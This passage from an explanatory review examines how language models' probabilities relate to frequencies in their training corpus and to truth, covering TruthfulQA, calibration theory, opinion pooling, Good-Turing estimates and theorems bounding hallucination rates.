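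More recent work on how models treat different kinds of source has mixed results. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that keeping details such as web addresses in news text during pretraining gives a modest but consistent benefit on questions whose correct answer depends on the place. Two other studies put conflicting claims in the prompt instead. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 openly available models favored governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible claim could reverse this. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently chose the trustworthy source, and the order of the sources affected some models. Llama models favored earlier sources, while GPT-4o often favored the last. A preference among sources in a prompt may have a different cause from one learned in training, so these two studies are only indirect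 evidence about what a base model absorbs from its corpus.

### Popular misconceptions and TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, the set of questions on which Andreas compared different prompts, tests whether models repeat errors that are both popular and consistent. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) gives the example of the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The false answer is often more common than the true one, so the benchmark is a harder test than an even split between them, and a model that matched the frequencies of its corpus would do badly on it.

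Early results fitted this expectation. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, says that large models of GPT-3's generation did worse than smaller ones, and attributes this to their being better at modelling the errors in the training data. By 2025 the trend had reversed, and the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often scored highest. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models approach the human baseline on the newer version of the benchmark, which gives one correct and one incorrect answer per question. In an experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), the openly available model gpt-oss-20b scored about 85 when given retrieved documents.

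This improvement is weak evidence that pretraining itself now favours truth over popular error. Leading models have been through post-training, which can teach them to reject misconceptions, and some may have been trained on the questions, which have been public for years. The format also gives clues to the correct answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that simple rules could score 79.6 per cent on the original multiple-choice version without using the questions.

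The newer version has a similar fault. Namjoo and colleagues trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, including their length and the number of negations and hedging words. It distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9 per cent of the time, again without the questions. Removing the pairs in which these features were most revealing left 476 of the 790 pairs and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52.2 per cent, close to chance. Fourteen openly available models ranked in much the same order on the reduced set as on the full set, with a correlation of 0.915, so surface clues probably do not account for most of the differences between those models.

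## Calibration to the corpus and calibration to the world

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she gives. One can check a language model in the same way by collecting the continuations to which it gave a 70 per cent probability. The model is calibrated to the corpus if 70 per cent of them are what actually comes next in the text, and calibrated to the world if 70 per cent of them are true.

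Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences about each of ten bridges, and for each bridge sixty sentences give one opening date and forty give another. A model that reproduces these shares gives each majority date a probability of 0.6. It is calibrated to the corpus, because 60 per cent of the sentences about each bridge give the majority date. If the majority date is right for six of the bridges, the model is also calibrated to the world. If it is right for only three, the model is still calibrated to the corpus, but the dates to which it gives 0.6 are true only 30 per cent of the time. The 1,000 sentences could be the same in both cases, so a model would need other evidence to identify the correct dates.

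Ten questions are too few to measure calibration reliably, because even a model calibrated to the world would get three or fewer of them right about one time in twenty by chance.

A model can be calibrated without matching the corpus on any particular question. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A model might likewise give one date for each of ten bridges a probability of 0.6, when 90 per cent of authors give that date for five of the bridges and 30 per cent do for the other five. The average share is 0.6, so the model is calibrated to the corpus, but its probability differs from the share of authors for every bridge.

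Kalai and colleagues use an even weaker condition in their proof that well-trained base models must make some errors. They take all the strings that a model gives more than a certain probability, and compare the total probability of these strings under the model and under the training distribution. They argue that the difference is small after pretraining, but point out that a model with no knowledge of the language could also meet this condition by giving every string the same probability.

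### Why training should remove large miscalibration

Suppose that whenever a model gives one of two possible continuations a probability of 0.7, that continuation follows only 60 per cent of the time. The average log loss in these cases is 0.696 nats, compared with 0.673 if the model gave 0.6. Replacing 0.7 with 0.6 would therefore lower the average loss on these predictions by 0.023 nats. The model could do this without learning anything more about the subject of the text, and a training process that lowers the loss should make corrections this simple.

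Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make this argument precise in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They call a model locally loss-optimal for a family of adjustments if none of those adjustments would lower its average loss. They consider the family of all rules that raise or lower the probability of the model's top answer based on its confidence in that answer. They prove that a model is locally loss-optimal for this family if and only if its confidence in its top answers is perfectly calibrated. Such a model can still be far from the best possible one, because learning new facts could also lower its loss.

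They also prove a version for imperfect calibration. If *c* is the average gap between confidence and frequency, then for cross-entropy loss it gives:

$$2c^2 \;\le\; \text{largest saving from rescaling} \;\le\; 4c$$

With a calibration gap of 0.1, rescaling can reduce the loss by at least 0.02 nats per answer. With a gap of 0.02, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.0008 nats, so training may put almost no pressure on the model to remove the last few hundredths of the gap.

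This reasoning applies to the loss on new text, not to the training loss, which a model could minimise by memorising its corpus. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models monitor the loss on text outside the training set and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training past that point, because they care about the number of misclassified images, which can fall while the loss rises. They think this is why some image classifiers are severely overconfident, while all the base language models they tested were well calibrated when answering directly.

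### When calibration to the text carries over to the truth

The theorem applies to the text on which the loss is computed. If that text is wrong about seven bridges out of ten, lowering the loss calibrates the model to those mistakes. A model can become calibrated to the world only if some of its training text contains correct answers to the kind of question people test it on.

Calibration to quizzes with correct answer keys is also calibration to the world, because the answer in the text is always true. A corpus might contain thousands of such quizzes, with each question occurring only once. The authors never disagree, but a model may still be unsure about a new question and give one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. If the answers it gave 0.6 matched the key only 30 per cent of the time, rescaling its probabilities would lower its loss on quizzes. The 0.6 reflects what the model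 has failed to learn, whereas in the bridge sentences it reflected disagreement among authors.

The answer keys need not be perfect. If 5 per cent of them are wrong at every level of confidence, a model perfectly calibrated to the keys is miscalibrated to the truth by at most 5 percentage points.

The model also has to treat the test question as a quiz question. If it combined quiz keys and careless forum posts in fixed proportions, it could be underconfident about the keys and overconfident about the posts, yet calibrated on average over both. Nakkiran and colleagues show that calibration on several kinds of text at once requires a larger family of adjustments, including rules that apply to only one kind. They expect a model to be calibrated on each kind if it can easily distinguish the kinds and can predict its own answers.

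Strictly, their theory covers only a model tested on the same distribution of questions and answers it trained on. They suggest that modern base models behave as if ordinary test questions met this condition, because the training corpora are so large and varied. They do not expect this for the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, so poor calibration there would be consistent with their theory. This exception is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a defender could explain any bad result by calling the questions unusual.

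### Confidence in an answer that has many wordings

Early measurements often used multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token, such as "B", and the model's confidence is the probability it assigns to that token. Nakkiran and colleagues cite two influential examples, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They helped establish that base models are often well calibrated on such questions, and that training on human ratings often makes calibration worse. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes the base models' advantage as a consistent finding, but criticises the GPT-4 report for recording the deterioration without analysing how the distribution of the model's scores changed.

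Open questions are harder, because "1932", "It opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1932" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore draw 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and group the answers by meaning. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so it is 0.7 if 35 of the 50 answers give 1932 in some form. The model counts as right if the largest group matches the correct answer.

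It is less obvious that training should calibrate this kind of confidence, because a model picks one token at a time and its first token may not settle the answer. Suppose a model's answers mean 1932 with probability 0.7, but the right probability is 0.6. Correcting this lowers the odds from 7:3 to 3:2, which requires multiplying the probability of every string that means 1932 by 9/14 and then dividing all the probabilities by their new total. The table shows how this changes the probabilities of the first token if half of the model's answers begin with "It".

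| First token | Old probability | Chance that the answer will be 1932 | Multiply by | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.30 |
| 1934 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| It | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.750 | 0.50 |

The multiplier is 1 − (5/14)*g*, where *g* is the chance that the answer will be 1932. The probability of the word "It" stays at 0.5, because answers that start with "It" give 1932 exactly as often as the model's answers do overall. The model makes the rest of the correction after "It opened in", where the probability of 1932 falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

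To make these changes, the model needs an estimate of *g* at every step, including before it writes the first word. This requires predicting which answer it is likely to give, but not which answer is correct. Such a prediction seems plausible for the capital of France, but much less so for a long calculation, where the model cannot predict the result until it has worked through the steps.

Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only part of this argument, the equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality. They assume that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy to learn. In support, they cite an earlier theorem that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, none of those adjustments can improve a network that minimises the loss among slightly larger networks. They also prove that a small circuit could compute the corrected token probabilities from the values of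 *g*, but this does not guarantee that training will find such a circuit.

### Measurements on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their predictions on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four sets of questions: school mathematics problems from GSM8K, mostly competition-level mathematics problems from OpenMathInstruct-2, general trivia from TriviaQA, and factual questions from SimpleQA, which its creators chose to be hard for earlier GPT models. Each prompt included five example questions answered in the desired style, which could be a bare answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought. They tested more than 650 combinations of model, style and question set, using up to 10,000 questions from each set.

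Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated to the correct answers when they answered briefly or in one sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. This differs from earlier results on multiple-choice questions, where calibration improved with size. It does fit the theory, which requires a model to predict its own answers but not to get them right. A small model that gives its top answer to a hard question a probability of 0.05 is calibrated if answers given that probability are right one time in twenty.

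The next table gives calibration errors on OpenMathInstruct-2 for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The error is a smoothed version of the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and 0 is perfect.

| Style of answer | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.941 to 0.951 |
| One sentence | 0.017 to 0.031 | 0.490 to 0.507 |
| Chain of thought | 0.202 to 0.230 | 0.099 to 0.154 |

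For direct answers, the base models' errors are so small that further rescaling would barely lower the loss. An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model is almost always certain and almost always wrong. The format may have contributed to this figure, because Qwen models in particular often wrote out their reasoning even when asked for a bare answer, and the researchers excluded responses that were too long. Post-training does not make every kind of confidence worse, since the post-trained models in the table were better calibrated than the base models with a chain of thought.

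A comparison of three related models gives better evidence about the cause. Other developers had trained the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 further in two stages, first on example conversations, with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining, and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with direct preference optimization (DPO). Calibration was still fairly good after the first stage, but the model was significantly miscalibrated after DPO. This suggests that the change of loss matters more than the switch to instructions and conversation, although the comparison covers only one sequence of models. In the 2025 preprint, Nakkiran and colleagues blamed instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, but in the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they blame instruction-tuning procedures more generally.

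Base models that used a chain of thought were underconfident on both sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 final answers was almost always right, but its share of the answers was often well below 100 per cent. For example, if 30 chains of thought reach the correct answer and 20 end in various mistakes, the model's confidence is 60 per cent, even if the most common answer to such questions is nearly always correct.

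The researchers also tested whether models that can better predict their own answers are also better calibrated. They trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to give each model's likely final answers immediately, even when it would normally use a chain of thought first. As expected, models whose answers were easy to predict had low calibration errors. But there were only 15 combinations of model size and answer style, and all those with high errors used a chain of thought, except the smallest model answering in full sentences. The correlation may therefore reflect some other difference between reasoning and answering directly.

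These results concern only the model's confidence in its most common answer. A model could assign this answer a well-calibrated probability of 0.6 and still divide the other 0.4 among the alternatives differently from the corpus. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect calibration for every possible answer at once, because the family of adjustments this would require is too large to learn. Their measurements are therefore strong evidence that base models' confidence is informative on ordinary quiz questions, but much weaker evidence that they reproduce the full spread of answers people give.

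A base model's good calibration can be useful even when post-training has made the resulting model less well calibrated. *BaseCal* (2026) converts a post-trained model's internal states back into approximations of the base model's, then uses the base model's output layer to estimate confidence in the post-trained model's answer. Across five datasets and three model families, the method reduced calibration error by an average of 42.9 per cent compared with the best alternatives that also needed no labelled answers.

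### Why an average of calibrated authors is too cautious

A model that averaged the forecasts of its corpus's authors would be miscalibrated to the world even if each author were calibrated, as long as their forecasts differed. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves this for any linear pool, or weighted average, that gives some weight to each forecast. The pool also lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities stay too far from 0 and 1. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) traces versions of this result back to 1995 for discrete outcomes and 2004 for continuous ones.

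For example, suppose two historians each look up half of a town's bridges in the records, chosen independently. Each gives the correct date a probability of 1 for the bridges she has looked up, and gives two possible dates 0.5 each for the rest. Both historians are calibrated. For a bridge that only one of them has looked up, the average of their probabilities for the correct date is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. But whenever the average gives a date 0.75, that date is correct, so the probability should have been 1.

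The general result has a short derivation. Let *p* and *q* be two calibrated probabilities for the same claim, let *Y* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let *m* = *wp* + (1 − *w*)*q* be their weighted average. Because *p* is calibrated, the average of *pY* over many claims equals the average of *p*², and the same goes for *q*. Writing E for the average over claims, it follows that:

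$$E[m(Y-m)] = w(1-w)\,E[(p-q)^2]$$

If *m* were calibrated, the left-hand side would be zero. The right-hand side is positive unless the two forecasts always agree or one of them has no weight. Since *Y* and *m* have the same mean, a positive value means that claims with a high pooled probability tend to be true more often than the pool implies, while those with a low pooled probability tend to be true less often.

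The formula also shows that the more the forecasts differ, the more cautious the pool becomes. *Forecast combinations* (2022) concludes from this that adding diverse forecasters can improve a single best estimate while making the probabilities worse. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes leaving out the highest and lowest forecasts. Ranjan and Gneiting instead pass the average through a fitted curve, which in the historians' case would turn 0.75 into 1.

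Suppose the two historians write many sentences about each bridge, and one who is unsure gives each date half the time. If they write equally often, 75 per cent of the sentences about a bridge that only one has looked up give the correct date. A model that reproduces this share is calibrated to the corpus but underconfident about the world. Training on these sentences would not correct it, because raising 0.75 to 1 would make the loss infinite whenever the other date appeared. Training on quizzes with correct answer keys could correct it, because raising the probability would then lower the loss. A prompt that made clear which historian was writing, and that she had looked up the bridge, would also correct it, because the model would then reproduce the share in her sentences alone, which is 100 per cent.

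Real authors differ from these historians in two ways that matter for the theorem. People who are 70 per cent sure of a date usually write only the date, so their text doesn't show their doubt. Many are also overconfident. Suppose each bridge has two possible dates, and two authors always sound certain but are each right about three quarters of the bridges, independently of each other. When they agree, their average gives a date a probability of 1, and that date is correct 90 per cent of the time. The average is still overconfident, but by 10 percentage points instead of 25. Because averaging adds caution that partly cancels the authors' overconfidence, we can't tell from the theorem alone whether a model trained on real text will be too cautious.

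When answering directly, the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested did not show the general underconfidence that a pool of calibrated authors would have. Either quiz-like text had calibrated them to correct answers or opposite errors had roughly cancelled out, and the measurements cannot show which. But averaging may help explain why chain-of-thought answers were underconfident. Each chain of thought leads to a fairly definite answer, and drawing 50 of them averages over many lines of reasoning, some containing mistakes. The most common answer is then right more often than its share of the 50 would imply. This resembles the theorem's effect, though the theorem does not strictly apply because a single chain of thought is not a calibrated forecast.

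## Rare facts and the errors a calibrated model makes

A pool averages several authors, but for many facts the corpus has only one. Suppose a village footbridge opened in 1951 and only a parish newsletter gives the year. The corpus share of 1951 is then 1, the same as if a thousand newsletters agreed on it. But after a single exposure, a model may not have retained the year. It then has to rely on the usual pattern of sentences about footbridges, in which "opened in" is followed by a year, often one from the 1950s or 1960s for small bridges in that region. If the model answers 1957, it gives a date that no author wrote for this bridge, in the same wording it would use for a date it had learned.

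### Why one document is seldom enough

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested models on several quiz collections. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention the same people, places or things as the question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the researchers report evidence that the relationship is causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the corpus.

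That estimate is four years old, and the count is only a rough measure of exposure, since a document can name a bridge and a year without saying that the bridge opened then. But the poll account has trouble explaining the basic finding. An undisputed fact has a share of 1 whether one document states it or ten thousand do, so a model that reproduced shares would be equally accurate on rare and common undisputed facts. The mixture account doesn't predict the difference either, unless we also assume that a model learns some components of the mixture badly.

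When an estimate rests on a single sentence in the corpus, some caution is reasonable, because the next author might disagree. But a parish newsletter is probably right about its own footbridge, so much of the lost accuracy must come from the model failing to learn what the sentence said. The model may then fall back on the counts for shorter, more common phrases, as the model in Nguyen's experiment often did.

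Models may not learn facts at a steady rate, either. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) cites experiments by Zucchet and colleagues (2025) in which models learning new facts went through plateaus, during which their recall hardly improved. The plateaus were shorter when the training data repeated a few facts very often and most facts rarely. If learning is uneven in this way, the probability a model gives a fact does not simply rise in proportion to how often the fact occurs.

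### Estimating how much the corpus leaves out

Other facts are missing from the corpus altogether. Nobody can count them directly, but the number of facts that occur exactly once gives an estimate of how much is missing. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a sample contains ten sentences, each giving one person's birthday. Four are about Ada, three are about Ben, and there is one each about Cleo, Dan and Eve. Three of the ten sentences are singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate is a 3/10 chance that the next sentence from the same source will be about somebody new.

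To see why, take away one sentence at a time and check whether the other nine mention the same person. They do for every sentence about Ada or Ben, but not for the sentences about Cleo, Dan and Eve. Someone who had read nine of the sentences would therefore have found the tenth to be about a new person in three cases out of ten. In general, if a sentence is about person *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected values for a sample of *N* sentences are:

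$$E[\text{share of singletons}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}, \qquad E[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}$$

The missing mass is the probability that the next sentence is about someone absent from the sample. Its expected value differs from that of its estimate by at most 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of sentences in the sample. In a particular sample, the estimate can be further off by chance. Kalai and colleagues quote a guarantee that, for a million sentences, the error is below about 0.006 with 99 per cent probability. For ten sentences, the same formula gives a limit above 1, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed 1.

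The estimate measures a share of sentences rather than a share of people. In the example, the singletons are three of the five people but account for only three of the ten sentences. A source could leave out most of a country's population and still have a small missing mass if nearly all of its sentences are about the same celebrities.

### From judging statements to writing them

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) used the Good-Turing estimate to derive a minimum error rate for language models. "Hallucination" usually means a plausible but false statement by a model. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* with the same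 bound.

Their proof starts from a different task, which is to judge whether a given string is valid. Half of the strings in this test are valid ones drawn from the source of the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test if we count a string as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The proof then relates the model's error rate when it writes to its error rate on the test:

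$$\text{errors in writing} \;\ge\; 2\times\text{errors in judging} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here |*V*| is the number of valid strings. The last term, *δ*, is the weak measure of miscalibration described earlier. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all strings above the threshold and the total the source gives them. Pretraining should make *δ* small.

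Suppose a woman's birthday appears nowhere in the corpus, and authors who write about her birthday always give the date. A model with no information about her gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the test counts every date as invalid. This is correct for the 364 wrong dates and incorrect for the right one. Valid strings make up half of the test, so the model misjudges half of it. Doubling that half gives 1, and subtracting the ratio of the two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") to the 364 wrong dates gives a guaranteed minimum error rate of 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

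If the model put all its probability on one date for this woman, such as 4 March, it would still be wrong with probability 364/365, and it would also be badly calibrated.

### What a singleton rate of 20 per cent guarantees

The Arbitrary Facts theorem applies this argument to a whole collection of such questions. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list of possible answers, and that no answer gives any information about another. The training text contains no false answers, but it may contain statements of ignorance. Then, with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

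$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

The first term, sr, is the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once divided by *N*, the number of training examples. The second term allows for lucky guesses. |*E*ᶜ| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, and the minimum is over all the questions. For birthdays the minimum is 364, which makes the term 0.0055. The third term covers sampling error and shrinks as the training data grow. The last term is the miscalibration, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

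As an example, Kalai and colleagues say that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, pretrained models should get at least 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong. This leaves out the correction terms, which matter a lot for small collections. The next table assumes a singleton rate of 20 per cent and perfect calibration. Its last column uses a second part of the theorem, which gives an upper limit on the errors of one particular calibrated model.

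| Training examples | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Upper limit for one calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate. This minimum approaches 20 per cent only as both the number of examples and the number of possible wrong answers grow. With 364 wrong dates, it cannot exceed 19.5 per cent.

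The figure for a million examples is low partly because the researchers rounded several quantities up to keep the formula's third term short. With the more exact quantities from the intermediate steps of their proof, the guaranteed minimum is about 17 per cent. It is therefore reasonable to expect an error rate near 20 per cent from a calibrated model under these assumptions, although the published theorem guarantees less.

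The calibrated model in the last column makes errors only about people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. It memorises every answer in the data, including those that occur only once. For the missing people, it answers "I don't know" as often as authors do and otherwise picks a date at random. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves that this model is calibrated at every threshold. The singletons only indicate how many questions about missing people remain, so the theorem does not mean that models get 20 per cent wrong because they forget the singletons. Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that real models can also forget singletons and so do worse than this ideal one.

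The error rate also holds only if questions about each person come up as often in use as in the training data. If users ask about obscure people more often than authors write about them, the error rate will be higher. On the other hand, few real facts are fully arbitrary. A model with no training data about a particular Finnish engineer can still guess, often correctly, that she was born in Finland.

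A low singleton rate does not make a model reliable, because the theorem gives only a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues point out that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which fits the theory because capitals appear often in the corpus. Books and articles also tend to appear many times, in reference lists and on their authors' websites, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination.

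Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may represent such facts poorly. Their simplest example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end with the same two words, so the model gives the same prediction after both. If the two sentences are equally common, the model must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

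### Tests with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They used the 2024 version of the bound, in which the rate of false statements is at least the singleton rate minus the miscalibration and some small corrections. Their first models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can start with one film's actor and end with another film's director, so it easily produces false combinations.

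As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. With perfect calibration, the bound would have required nearly all statements to be false at a singleton rate of 100 per cent. The observed 50 per cent is consistent with the bound only because miscalibration rose too. Miao and Kearns found that the size of the relationship varied considerably with the model and the data, and they treat the theory as a guide to its direction. The trend may also have a simpler explanation. A sample of fixed size with fewer singletons usually contains fewer different facts for a bigram model to mix up.

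They then continued training two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2 on invented biographies, varying the singleton rate from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Each biography included a name, a birth date, a hometown, a college, a major, a job title and an employer. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and wrote fewer false statements.

Miao and Kearns also made some models less calibrated on purpose by repeating a small part of the training data. For the smallest T5 model, trained on data with a singleton rate of about 28 per cent, they repeated 5 per cent of the biographies ten times in the last third of training. The rate of false statements fell by about 40 per cent, while the model's accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed near its level before the repetition. With ordinary training, accuracy continued to improve slowly, but the rate of false statements stayed high.

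The same treatment instead made GPT-2's false statements more frequent. Repetition at the start of training lowered GPT-2's rate of false statements by 8 to 10 per cent but did not lower T5's. Most current language models have the same basic design as GPT-2, so the 40 per cent figure is a poor guide to how repetition would affect them. The original theory does not explain the difference because it includes neither a model's design nor when the miscalibration arises.

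Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition works by moving probability towards facts the model has learned well, which leaves less for uncertain ones. They see this as a reason to reconsider deduplication, the common practice of removing repeated text. They also warn that a model could bring up the repeated facts too often. Their experiment is not an entirely independent check on the theory. They thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the published version lists two reviewers whose initials and institutions match those of Kalai and Vempala.

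### Whether a badly calibrated model can avoid errors

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a badly calibrated model can avoid the errors that calibration would force it to make only if it stops producing new statements. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements absent from its corpus.

Their argument uses two assumptions from Kalai and Vempala. True statements are rare among all possible statements, with at most *K* of them, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the corpus. If there are |*U*| unseen statements, the chance that any one of them is true is then at most *K*/|*U*|. A model that spreads its probability widely gives most of it to false statements, because most unseen statements are false. A model that concentrates its probability on one unseen statement will almost certainly have picked a false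 one. With a probability of at least 1 − *ε*:

$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\ge\; \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\varepsilon\,|U|}\right)$$

For example, suppose the birthdays of 200,000 people are missing from the corpus. Of the 73 million possible statements about their birthdays, one in 365 is true. If a model gives these statements a total probability of 10 per cent, then with 95 per cent confidence, at least 9.5 of those 10 percentage points fall on false statements. The calculation holds whether or not the model is calibrated. This fits Miao and Kearns's explanation of their experiment, in which miscalibration helped by moving probability back to statements in the training data.

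Unlike one of Kalai and Vempala's earlier bounds, this bound also does not weaken as the corpus grows. Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate false statements in a model that innovates. More data can still make false statements rarer, because a larger corpus covers more of its source, so a calibrated model gives less probability to new statements.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true rules out learning from one statement about another, which is a large part of what makes language models useful. A model that has learned addition can correctly write "17 + 38 = 55" without having seen that sum. The result is convincing for birthdays and similar facts, but it gives no reason to think that most new sentences a model writes are false.

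Das and Srivastava tested the idea on a case where this assumption probably fails. They trained simple models that used up to six previous words on 2,350 short customer reviews. People and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review. For every judge, the failure rate closely tracked the innovation rate. But a text can pass as a review without being true, so the test measured fluency more than factual accuracy. A model that uses more previous words also copies more of its training text and writes more fluently, which could produce the same pattern even if the theory were wrong.

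According to Kalai and colleagues, theoretical results by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

### Abstaining and looking facts up

Researchers disagree about whether these results make hallucination inevitable. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) titled their paper *Hallucination is Inevitable*. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of base models. As a counterexample, they describe a simple system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It would be of limited use, but it would never output a falsehood if its database were correct.

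The theorem allows for such a system through its last term. Suppose a model knows every birthday in its corpus and says "I don't know" about everyone else, while authors always give a date. Its error rate is zero, but for people missing from the corpus, it assigns probability 1 to a response that authors never give. Its miscalibration *δ* therefore equals the missing mass, which is about 0.2 if the singleton rate is 20 per cent. Subtracting this from the singleton rate reduces the guaranteed minimum error rate to zero. This is why Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has learned not to hallucinate to be poorly calibrated.

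That is poor calibration to the corpus but not necessarily to the world, since every date such a model gives could be correct. The two differ because people choose what to write about. The writer of an obituary usually knows when the person was born, and someone who doesn't know rarely mentions it. A model that reproduces the corpus therefore gives dates as confidently as people who had looked them up.

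Adding more statements of ignorance to the corpus would not solve this, because they reflect what their writers don't know rather than what the model doesn't know. Suppose a quarter of the writers who discuss a person's birthday say that they don't know it. A calibrated model will then say "I don't know" a quarter of the time, whether or not it has learned the date. For someone missing from the corpus, it will still give a wrong date about three quarters of the time.

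Comparing two sampled answers to the same question can reveal some of the gaps in a model's knowledge. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the two answers will agree about once in 365 tries, whereas answers about a well-known birthday will nearly always agree. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the correct date is in autumn.

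In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested this method on four post-trained models, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged its answers inconsistent. The table gives the percentage of questions in each category. The percentage of wrong answers is the published accuracy minus the published net score, which deducts one point per error.

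| Model | One answer: correct | One answer: wrong | One answer: abstained | Consistency check: correct | Consistency check: wrong | Consistency check: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed between a third and about two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by 3 to 13 percentage points. It does not catch errors that a model makes consistently, such as popular misconceptions. It also lowers a model's score on any benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this discourages developers from adopting such methods.

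They propose stating the penalty for errors in each question, so that a model can decide whether to guess. If a wrong answer loses three points and a correct one gains one, guessing is better than abstaining, on average, only when the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. With this penalty and without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain every time. They had been told the penalty and could say "I don't know", but they still guessed too often.

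Looking up a fact can put the date in the text that the model continues. Kandpal and colleagues found that supplying retrieved documents made accuracy less dependent on how often the training data mentioned a fact. If a search returns the parish newsletter, the model can copy 1951 from it, even if one exposure during training was not enough to learn the date. But a search will fail for birthdays that are not published anywhere, and the system must then either guess or say that it doesn't know.

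## How much of the corpus's spread sampling reproduces

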